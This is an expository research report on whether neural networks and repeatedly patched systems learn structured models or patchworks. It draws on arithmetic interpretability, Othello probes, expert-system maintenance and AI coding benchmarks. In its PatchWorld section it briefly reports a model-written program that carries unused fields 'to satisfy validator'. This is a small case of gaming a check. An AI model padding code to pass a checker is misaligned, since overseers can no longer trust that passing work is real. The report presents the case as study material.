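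To tell a patchwork from a structured model, one has to check whether the new answers are the ones the edit implies. If someone changes 7 + 5 from 12 to 13 in the table of digit sums, all 199 affected answers rise by 1, 10 or 11, depending on where the 7 and 5 appear. Baser and colleagues' measures would show that those answers had changed, but not whether they had all changed by the right amount.

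## What has been found inside language models?

Researchers have traced arithmetic in several language models to single neurons, but disagree about whether those neurons carry out a method or a collection of tricks.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights. Their running example is the prompt "226 - 68 =". Llama3-8B reads and writes each whole number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it has to produce 158 in one step and can't write the answer digit by digit.

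To find the parts that matter, researchers ran the model on 226 − 68 but replaced one component's activation with its activation on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted a component as important if this made the right answer much less likely. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt. From about the middle of the model onwards, neurons at that position build up the answer. These neurons are units in the blocks that process each position separately, between attention steps. For each of the four basic operations, the model needs only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of its 16 later layers.

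### Subtraction by vote

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two identical numbers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such heuristic.

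A few patterns together can identify 158, though none can alone. In the table, the first heuristic is the real one from layer 24, and the other three are invented for illustration. Each heuristic adds one vote to every answer that fits it.

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | From 140 to 165 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
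| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

No other number gets all four votes. Without the "even" heuristic, 158 would tie with 153 and 163, and other heuristics would have to break the tie.

Two ablation experiments support this account. In one, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. The loss was partial because the model uses several heuristics on each problem and many neurons miss some of the cases their pattern should cover.

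In the other experiment, they chose neurons for each problem separately, using only its numbers and its correct answer to decide which heuristics should apply. Disabling these neurons lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both at the end of training and at every earlier stage they tested. The heuristics had accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

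### Is a bag of heuristics a patchwork?

Nikankin and colleagues place this mechanism between memorisation and a general algorithm. Counting the problems each neuron applies to leads to the same conclusion. There are about 500,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 and no negative answers. The model handles them with about 3,200 important neurons, so it can't be storing one answer per neuron. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 applies to about 26,000 of those subtractions, or 5%, and a neuron for even results applies to half. Each neuron is therefore far more general than an entry in a table of answers, which covers one subtraction, but less general than a rule for carrying.

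If the neurons covered every possible last digit and a regular series of ranges, their combined outputs would determine every answer, and the "bag" of heuristics would be a systematic and sound method of arithmetic. According to one account, the networks that learned modular addition work in a similar way. If the neurons cover the digits and ranges unevenly, some answers will get too little support.

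The model's mistakes suggest that its heuristics work somewhat unevenly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more heuristics applied to the failed problems, but they contributed slightly less in total to the right answer.

### Digits, rotations and rough estimates

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that the neurons are more organised than a loose collection. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, and found largely separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds. To test the groups, they ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573.

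In Llama3-8B, replacing the units group produced exactly the intended mixture for 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. In the larger Llama3-70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%, although when the answer's probabilities shifted, they shifted mainly towards the intended mixture. The groups are also large. In Llama3-8B they take up an average of 60% of the neurons in a layer, compared with 1.5% for the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found sufficient.

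Each column seems to have its own mechanism, as in a program with three copies of the rule, so these groups don't make the model a carrying machine. Baeumel and colleagues also chose problems without carries for their main experiment. When they replaced the units group's activations with those from 347 + 415 = 762, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The new units digit appeared, but mostly without the carry that should have accompanied it, so the model probably handles carries elsewhere.

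Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may partly be fragments of these digit circuits. A neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 responds to numbers ending in 4 or 9, so it could belong to the units group. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 detects a 9 in the hundreds column. In a small check of the neurons most sensitive to each column, the team found both kinds of heuristic in the expected groups. The idea fits the neuron for results from 150 to 180 less well, because that neuron depends on the hundreds and tens digits together and so isn't a fragment of either column's circuit alone.

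Two other accounts from 2025, which Baeumel and colleagues summarise, also describe more order than the word "bag" suggests. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models place numbers on a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and add them by rotation, much as the small networks do in modular addition. If a full turn is ten steps, turning 7 steps and then 5 more makes one full turn plus 2 steps, and 2 is the last digit of 12. The same method gives the last digit of every sum.

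Anthropic researchers traced two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. One estimates the rough size of the answer and the other works out its last digit exactly. For 27 + 35, the rough path might narrow the answer to a number from 58 to 67. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 2, so the two paths together give 62 without a separate carrying step. If the rough estimate were 10 too low, the answer would be 52, which the carrying machine also prints when its carry is disabled. An error of exactly 10 could therefore come from either mechanism.

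Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use wave-like features of this kind, but think they are only part of the mechanism and that many heuristics are built on top of them. These accounts may therefore conflict less than they seem to. For example, a neuron that detects even results could get its information from a rotation, and a neuron that detects a range could belong to the rough path.

### The same neurons in symbols, code and stories

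The experiments so far used arithmetic problems written in symbols. A model might have one set of neurons for "226 - 68 =", another for the same subtraction in a line of Python code, and a third for a story about someone who gives away 68 of 226 marbles. Performance does depend on the format. On the same 2,520 multiplication problems, Llama3-8B got 97% right when they were written as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as stories.

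Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, listed the 200 most important neurons in each layer separately for each of the three formats. In Llama3-8B, 784 neurons were on all three lists for addition. Lists of the same size drawn at random would be expected to share less than one neuron in the whole model.

They then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another. During the failed attempt, they set the shared neurons to their activations from the successful one. With about the top 50 neurons per layer from each format's list, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

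Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. But the activations transferred from a successful run may carry the answer with them. For addition in symbols, about four in five of the pattern labels for the shared neurons concern the result, such as its range or its digits, while the rest concern the numbers being added. Activations representing "between 150 and 180", "even" and so on would push a failed run towards 158 however the model had arrived at them. If activations from a problem with different numbers made the model give that problem's answer, this would show that the transfer supplies an answer rather than repairing the calculation. Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched problems, but don't report its result.

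The role of a shared neuron can also vary between formats. On average, only 31% of these neurons received exactly the same set of heuristic labels in all three formats, though partial agreement was much higher, and both rates were well above chance.

The model seems at least to use the same final stage, a bag of heuristics, for different kinds of question, so local rules can be reused across contexts. This doesn't prove that it has a structured model of arithmetic, because even a table of sums could serve several question formats if earlier processing converted each question into a lookup. Reuse across formats is separate from reuse across sums, and the evidence for reuse across sums is that the heuristics apply to many sums.

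### Which is longer, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

A bag of heuristics can also be very small. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models which of two quantities was larger. One sound method is to convert both to the same unit, so that 110 cm and 1.2 m become 1.1 m and 1.2 m. A model could also combine two cues: 110 is larger than 1.2, but a centimetre is smaller than a metre. This always gives the right answer if the model uses the exact sizes of both differences. A model that uses only their directions will give the same answer for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, and one of those answers will be wrong.

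The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, preferred one quantity over the other. For metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference accounted for 2% of the variation in its preferences, while which length each of the two cues favored accounted for 76%. Sasaki and colleagues also found directions in the model's activations that matched the two cues. Altering these changed the model's choices more reliably than altering the directions that matched the converted quantities.

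They don't rule out other mechanisms, and the converted quantities also had some influence. But if their account is right, the model applies the same two cues to millimetres, miles and kilograms. Like counting pulleys, this is closer to one crude rule than to a patchwork.

### A board built from local rules

Networks trained on the board game Othello show how a bag of heuristics and a world model can coexist. Melanie Mitchell describes this research in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million sequences of legal moves. It received only square names, such as E3 and D3, and no information about a board or discs that flip.

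They then tried to read the board from the network's activations. Simple linear readouts failed to tell black, white and empty squares apart. More complex readouts were about 98% accurate, but these are powerful enough to work out the board from the list of moves themselves, so their accuracy was weak evidence about the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues later tested whether simple readouts could tell if a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than if it was black or white, and these got 99.5% of the squares right. When they edited the activations to change the contents of a square, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board.

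If an edit like this changes a model's behaviour, that doesn't prove the edited direction has one fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single set of numbers to add to a language model's activations, and adding it at four different strengths produced four different behaviours. This problem applies less to the Othello result, because the researchers chose their directions to read the board rather than to produce particular moves, and the new moves still matched the edited board.

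In 2024, a group of students found that the network works out the board using many rules, each covering a small part of it. One neuron, for example, represents the rule that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. Another represents the rule that B4 is empty if it doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves. Some rules are wrong in some positions, and some contradict each other, but together they almost always produce the right board. The students' best guess was that there is no single compact method behind these rules, though they could not exclude one.

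Both findings can hold because they describe different stages of the same computation. The network applies many local rules to work out what is on each square, then uses the resulting board to predict its next move. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires the network to contain the board and use it, but not to compute it in any particular way, so a board computed by many local rules can still qualify.

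The design of a transformer also makes separate rules hard to avoid. A programmer can write one rule for flipping discs and loop it over every square and direction. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the list of moves, but not at every square of the board. So it may have to store the rule for B4 separately from the same rule for F6, just as one of the adding programs kept 100 copies of the carrying rule. If so, the copies reflect what the network can do in a fixed number of layers as well as what it learned about the game.

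Mitchell argues that a bag of heuristics wouldn't adapt easily to a 10-by-10 board. That is probably true, but failure on the larger board would by itself be weak evidence that a network relies on heuristics, because the network has no symbols for the extra squares. Fine-tuning on new tasks provides stronger evidence, and the results are mixed. Othello training helped a transformer learn to count discs but didn't help it learn random labels for whole boards.

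### Does each neuron have one job?

The arithmetic and Othello studies both depend on working out what single neurons do, which many researchers had thought was mostly hopeless. For example, a well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network has more concepts than neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers therefore often trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that instead.

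Several results from 2026 challenge this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit can be described using no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. On this account, many apparent mixtures are natural extensions of a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

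Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, though some combine unrelated roles. Given short descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

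In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported similar findings from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

If these claims hold, they are evidence against entanglement, but they don't show whether the network has split one concept into many disconnected copies. In the table of 10,000 sums with one wire for each entry, every wire has exactly one function, yet the table is a pure patchwork. The two units behind the fractured row of pixels also had one function each.

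Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single clear output and the model reuses it, but learning something new about the Gospel should not change the model's answers about passwords. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. This makes the fact easier to read, but it doesn't show whether the neurons work together as one representation or as several independent routes to the same answer.

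A model with clean neurons may still use many of them. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92% of neuron activations at each step with only a 2.9% rise in the loss. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Within each of the four main families, larger models needed more neurons for each prediction, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. These counts alone can't show whether the extra neurons hold finer distinctions or repeat existing ones.

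### Correct answers, chosen labels, small models

Nikankin and colleagues, like Naganna and colleagues, identified the important neurons using only problems that the model answered correctly. This keeps out noise, but the resulting circuit describes how the model works when it succeeds. If the model switches to another method on hard problems and usually fails with it, the search will miss that method. The comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers helps only a little, because it measures heuristics that the researchers had already found using correct answers.

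Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic they use to label neurons by looking at the neurons' activity, and they acknowledge that this builds in human expectations. A neuron gets a label if the heuristic would pick out at least 60% of the problems on which the neuron responds most strongly. Suppose a neuron's response rises and falls in a smooth wave and peaks whenever a sum ends in 2. It would count as a heuristic for that digit, because its strongest responses all come from sums ending in 2. But its weaker responses to sums ending in 1 and 3 are what one would expect from part of a rotation. A high share of labelled neurons is therefore good evidence that the neurons follow simple patterns, but much weaker evidence that no larger method connects them.

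The way a model reads numbers also affects what researchers find. Gemma 2 9B reads and writes one digit at a time, so after "347 + 231 =" it only has to produce a 5. Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for that first digit, a smaller group for the tens digit, and none for the units. They suggest that the smaller group checks for a carry. Looking one digit ahead isn't always enough to get the first digit right, because a carry can start in the units: 248 + 351 is 599, but 248 + 357 is 605.

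The models in these studies are small, open and mostly a few years old. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the single-neuron results to carry over to the leading companies' models, but notes that outsiders can't check this when the designs are secret. The strongest models also rarely have to answer in one step. A model that writes out its working can add long numbers column by column and use its heuristics only for sums such as 7 + 5. The written procedure would then be the same as the carrying machine's, even if each digit came from the combined outputs of separate neurons.

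However, leading models increasingly manage without such written steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its earlier main aim of fully breaking models down into understandable parts, and now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

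## Does improving a system by repeated fixes produce a patchwork?

In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics for arithmetic built up gradually during training. This does not show that every system that grows by small additions ends up as a patchwork. The individual changes to a network's weights are hard to interpret, so the general claim is easier to check in expert systems and ordinary programs, where developers can list every fix and see how it affected the rest of the system.

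### Rules that got in each other's way

An expert system applies rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used one called XCON to configure its computers. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to change that DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and was writing a successor in it.

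Some of this work was unavoidable, because new computers need new rules under any design. But Gaines and Compton describe a general problem with large rule bases in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*. The rules look separate, yet a small change to one can have major effects because the rules interact.

Compton and Jansen's example is Garvan ES-1, a system that interpreted about 6,000 thyroid tests a year from 1984. It reached about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. They attribute the difficulty to experts justifying a conclusion instead of reporting how they reached it, because the justification holds only in its original context. For example, a high level of the hormone TSH may be a good reason for diagnosis 11 in a patient whose other thyroid readings are low. But the rule "high TSH means diagnosis 11" would also apply to patients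 whose other readings are high, some of whom have diagnosis 46.

Repairing any part of such a rule base disturbs others, so it isn't a patchwork in the sense used here. It is more like the entangled network that generated the image of the skull.

### Fixes that can't spread

Compton and Jansen responded with a method called ripple-down rules. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert attaches an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer. The exception can change the system's answer only for cases that rule used to decide.

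In one of Gaines and Compton's examples, the system gives a patient diagnosis 11 when the right one is 15. The expert compares this patient with the earlier one who prompted the rule for diagnosis 11. One difference is that the database lists the new patient as "sick" and the earlier one as not sick, so the expert adds "if sick, diagnosis 15" beneath that rule. The earlier patient's diagnosis stays the same.

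Rebuilding Garvan ES-1 in this way reduced it to about 550 simpler rules. Experts could add ten rules an hour, up from about two a day, though some of that gain may have come from doing the job a second time.

Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, notes that in the purer versions of the method nobody deletes or changes a rule. The result is therefore very close to a pure patchwork and is easy to maintain. The drawback appears when a change affects every case. Richards describes a system with five rules for identifying a frog, a toad, a leopard, a panther and a tiger. If the expert then wants it to report the type of animal too, each rule needs its own exception, for a total of ten rules. A version that allows several conclusions per case needs only eight, because one rule can cover all the mammals.

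*Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) reports that one expert system always needed one more important addition. It also cites a warning that improving a system may require reorganising it on a large scale. A method that never changes old rules can't reorganise them.

### Corrections that depend on errors

Machine learning gave engineers new ways to stack one fix on another. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues described the problems they had seen at Google. "Technical debt" means the problems a quick solution causes later, such as extra work whenever someone changes the system.

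One source of debt is the correction cascade. Suppose a model's delivery estimates are always 10 minutes too short in one city, so an engineer trains a second model that adds 10 minutes there. If someone later corrects the first model, the final estimates become 10 minutes too long. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, because making one component more accurate makes the whole system worse. They suggest giving the original model information that distinguishes the cases, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

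Old fixes can also survive after newer ones have made them unnecessary. Sculley and colleagues recommend removing each input signal in turn and checking whether the predictions get worse. Their account is based on engineering experience rather than measurement, but it matches what happened with expert systems. Repeated fixes can leave a system's parts too separate or too entangled, and containing each fix prevents only the entanglement.

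### Mending a simulated world

A newer system lets us observe a language model making the repairs. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a model write Python programs that simulate seven text-based environments, including mazes, a household, a web shop and the word game Wordle. Each program keeps a record of the situation, updates it after each action, and prints the text that should come next. The language model had only recordings of what an agent saw and did, without access to the environment's hidden state.

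It first wrote a program from a small selection of recorded steps, including successes and failures for each type of action. A checker then ran the program on recorded episodes and listed every mismatch. The language model received a summary of the mismatches, with up to 16 of them in full, and wrote several new versions. The loop kept the best version if it lowered the total error score, and otherwise stopped.

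As with the adding machines, a program can match the recordings without having learned the rules. In a maze, it could store every recorded move, such as right from (3, 4) to (3, 5), instead of using the rule that a move right adds 1 to the second coordinate unless a wall is in the way.

Bai and colleagues discouraged memorising in several ways. The contrasting examples forced the program to handle conditions such as walls, and the required layout separated the rules for actions from the wording of the output. They also calculated the error score on validation episodes that the language model had not seen when it wrote the first program. They say this makes the loop reject patches that merely memorise.

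This last safeguard is weaker than it sounds because, in their algorithm, the mismatches shown to the language model come from the same validation episodes. A patch with 16 special cases would therefore lower the score and pass the check, as long as it broke nothing else. The check is better at catching regressions, cases that worked before a change and fail after it.

A third set of episodes provides better evidence, because it played no part in the repairs. An agent completed 72.9% of the tasks in this set with the repair loop and 65.0% when Bai and colleagues left it out, so the fixes also helped with new cases.

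### What the repairs left behind

Those figures come from a version of PatchWorld with an added lookup table. The table stored the exact result of each situation and action in the training data, unless the recordings conflicted. This is a simple form of agent memory, and it helped more often where situations recurred more often. It had an entry for 87% of new steps in the mazes, but for none in the web shop.

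The table made the predicted text more accurate, raising a measure of word overlap from 0.57 to 0.69. But agents completed more tasks without it, 76.4% compared with 72.9%. About two-thirds of that difference comes from the mazes, where the success rate was 100% without the table and 83% with it. There were only 26 mazes, and the published scores are consistent with a test on just six, so one failed maze could account for most of the difference. A separate neural model gives stronger evidence that matching the text isn't enough. Its word overlap was 0.85, but agents that used it completed only 63.5% of tasks.

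The programs themselves also helped only modestly. An agent that chose its actions without any simulation completed 74.4% of tasks, and one that used a language model to predict outcomes completed 75.7%. The programs' clearer advantage was that they took less compute, since the language model needed about 64,000 tokens per task to make the same predictions.

The same loop produced both tidy and patchy code. The finished maze program has four short movement rules that apply at every position. The program for a simulated science laboratory repeats its code for cleaning up room names and lists the same nine rooms at least twice. The household program has five extra fields that play no part in its predictions and, according to a comment, are there "to satisfy validator".

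A maze may be easier to unify than a laboratory, which would fit Freeborn's view that unification depends on the domain. Either way, one can't tell from the repeated fixes alone whether the resulting program will be a patchwork or a structured model.

### Asking an agent to extend its own code

Most software keeps receiving new requests, so *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an AI agent has to keep extending its own program. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, more complex search patterns, automatic corrections and finally three more languages. At each stage, the agent receives the new request and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

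They measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. A function's complexity here is

number of paths × √(number of lines)

Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and four functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a complexity of 160 and each small one has 20, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

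Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Duplication almost doubled from the first stage to the last. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, like the adding program with 100 copies of the carrying rule.

The agents' programs had both duplicated code and high erosion, but the two measures correspond to different problems. Duplicated code is a sign of a patchwork, while high erosion is closer to entanglement, because the logic for many cases runs through the same large function.

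Human programmers' code also got worse, but by less. In 473 open-source projects, verbosity averaged 0.19, compared with 0.44 for the agents, and erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects. It rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the steps aren't equivalent, because an agent's step added a whole feature to a young program, while a human step was a sampled change to a project that might be years old.

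Adding new features also seems to have often broken old ones. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test of the new feature at 28.1% of stages, but passed all the old tests as well at only 14.8%. So at nearly half of the stages where it passed every new test, it failed at least one old test. These failures aren't necessarily all regressions, because the old tests include some that the agent had never passed. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark that chained an agent's changes across 98 milestones, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

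Telling the agents to avoid verbose and over-engineered code made their initial code better but generally didn't slow its decline. With this instruction, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT 5.4 was an exception, and its code improved from start to finish.

These results show what agents did without a reward for tidying up their code. Telling them to write clean code only partly tested what they could do, and stronger coding models have appeared since.

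### How small steps can lead to a better theory

The opposite view is that small changes are the only practical way to reach a good theory. In *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023) propose that people come to understand the world by trying small variations on their current theory, or recombining parts of it, and keeping what helps. They argue that there are far too many possible theories to compare, and that a large random change to a working theory will almost always make it worse. They compare this gradual search to biological evolution, which built the eye through many small changes, each of which helped or at least did little harm.

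In their account, people also store useful fragments and reuse them as single units, so a small step can accomplish more. For example, someone who works out carrying from scratch for each column needs many steps every time, but once they have stored carrying as a single unit, they can apply it to another column in one step.

Their proposal is theoretical, but the networks discussed earlier show that small steps can produce structure. The orderly Picbreeder skull evolved through small changes, and the general method that networks learn in grokking developed gradually while measured accuracy stayed flat.

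Fixes can turn into a better rule. Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. A user points out that 1700 wasn't one in the Gregorian calendar, and the programmer adds an exception. Another user reports the same error for 1800, and the programmer adds a second exception.

When a third user reports an error for 1900, the programmer notices that all three reported years end in 00. A stored test lists 2000 as a leap year, so the new rule cannot exclude every year ending in 00. The programmer replaces the exceptions for 1700 and 1800 with a rule that a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The table compares the possible versions.

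| Version of the program | Rules and exceptions | Wrong years from 1600 to 2399 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year divisible by 4 | 1 | 6 |
| With exceptions for 1700 and 1800 | 3 | 4 |
| With a third exception, for 1900 | 4 | 3 |
| No leap years ending in 00 | 2 | 2 |
| Years ending in 00 only if divisible by 400 | 2 | 0 |

The programmer only responded to complaints, one at a time. Unlike the others, the last response replaced earlier fixes instead of adding to them.

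### Signs of consolidation

Someone with a record of a system's fixes could look for this kind of consolidation without knowing in advance what the right rule is.

One sign is that the system gets shorter relative to the number of cases it handles, which is a rough version of description length. The third exception would have made the calendar program longer, while the rewrite made it shorter and more accurate. Counting rules or branches is better than counting characters, because shorter variable names also reduce the character count. The set of test cases has to stay the same, or dropping support for difficult cases would look like progress.

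Old fixes should also become redundant. After the rewrite, the programmer can delete the exceptions for 1700 and 1800 without changing any answer. To check for this, one can remove each fix and rerun the tests, as Sculley and colleagues do with input signals. But if there are two copies of the same fix, each will look redundant while the other is there, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. Removing all the apparently redundant fixes together exposes this, because the tests then fail.

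A third sign is that the system starts to solve new cases without a new fix, which is close to Lakatos's standard for a good change to a theory. The exception for 1700 corrects only that year, while the final rule also gets 2100, 2200 and 2300 right. The cases must differ from earlier ones, because a lookup table can handle repeats. The table in PatchWorld had an entry for most steps in the mazes because the same situations kept coming back.

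The number of regressions per fix is the easiest sign to misread, because a low count may just mean that each fix is isolated, as ripple-down rules guarantee by design. The exceptions for 1700 and 1800 caused no regressions, but a rule that no year ending in 00 is a leap year would have made the answers for 1600 and 2000 wrong. Consolidation should produce few regressions and solve many new cases, while an entangled system should produce many regressions whether or not it solves new cases.

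Few of the processes described here would reward a developer for consolidating. PatchWorld's loop accepts a new version only if the errors go down, so it would reject a rewrite that deleted redundant code and left every prediction the same. That may be one reason the unused fields survived in the household program. The new leap-year rule made its program tidier, but it got through the loop because it also corrected a mistake.

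## How would one build a test that could settle the matter?

Every measure discussed so far can mislead. Spare copies can hide the loss of an important part, a longer table passes a test on longer numbers, and unrelated facts can return after partial retraining. Using several measures at once helps only if the tester knows what each one responds to. The tester can learn this by trying them on networks whose inner workings are already known.

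The test below is this report's own proposal and combines published methods. The tester builds networks that work in a chosen way, uses them to pick the measures, and then applies those measures to ordinary trained networks to see whether these networks fall into two groups.

### Four networks with the same answers

A planted system is one whose builder decided in advance how it would work. The test needs four kinds of planted network that all give the same answers to the 10,000 two-digit sums.

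| | No spare copies | Three copies and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | Plain table | Tripled table |
| Structured | Plain carrying machine | Tripled carrying machine |

The test has to vary redundancy separately from structure. If every planted patchwork had spare copies and no structured network did, a measure that detected only spare copies would seem to detect structure perfectly.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Some of the blocks it produces work as look-up tables, so it should be able to build both kinds of machine. The input could list the four digits and leave three blank slots for the answer. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so all three slots of the carrying machine could share one table of digit sums. Each slot would read the digits in its own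 column and any carry from the columns to its right. In the patchwork, each slot would read all four digits and look up the whole sum.

But unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations, and each variable has its own reserved space. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known programs. During training, they replaced an internal value in both the program and the network with its value from another input, and trained the network to match the program's output. For example, if the carry from 27 + 35 replaces the missing carry in 21 + 32, the program prints 63 instead of 53, and the network should too.

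After this training, parts of the network that match nothing in the program can still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by also swapping the values of those parts and penalising any change in the output. Without this penalty, a network planted without spare copies might develop some. For the tripled networks, the program could include the three copies and the vote, so that corrupting one copy does not change the answer but corrupting two in the same way does.

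The penalty works only on the kind of input used in training. The leftover parts could interfere again on three-digit numbers, so the builder has to check the planted mechanism on those too.

Sun and Toneva (2026) provide the closest published precedent for this step in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list, and two use counting to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 network variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate, and used them to test a measure of whether two networks work in the same way. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

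All six programs apply a general rule, so none of these networks is a patchwork. Networks that are 96% accurate can still make different mistakes. For the adding networks, the tester could make 100 variants of each of the four kinds and keep only those that get all 10,000 sums right.

Building some of the networks by other methods would help, in case a measure is detecting a quirk of one compiler. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) installs a symbolic program as a circuit's attention mechanism and then adjusts only weights that have no effect once the program is disabled. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) covers 17 tasks, including adding five-digit numbers.

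### What each measure should show

The table gives the predictions for ideal versions of the four networks. A "part" is one stored entry or one rule, and the voters are left out.

| Measure | Plain table | Tripled table | Plain carrying machine | Tripled carrying machine | Separates patchwork from structured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse: sums that use a given part | 1 | 1 | 199 or 6,975 | 199 or 6,975 | Yes |
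| Errors after changing one part's weights | One isolated error | None | Many, with one pattern | None | **Not with spare copies** |
| Sums lost when one part is removed | 1 | 0 | Up to 6,975 | 0 | **Not with spare copies** |
| Unpractised sums that return after partial repair | None | None | Nearly all | Nearly all, perhaps slowly | Yes |
| Clock times learned from a few examples | Only those practised | Only those practised | Nearly all | Nearly all, perhaps slowly | Yes |
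| Three-digit sums | None | None | All, if there is room | All, if there is room | Yes |

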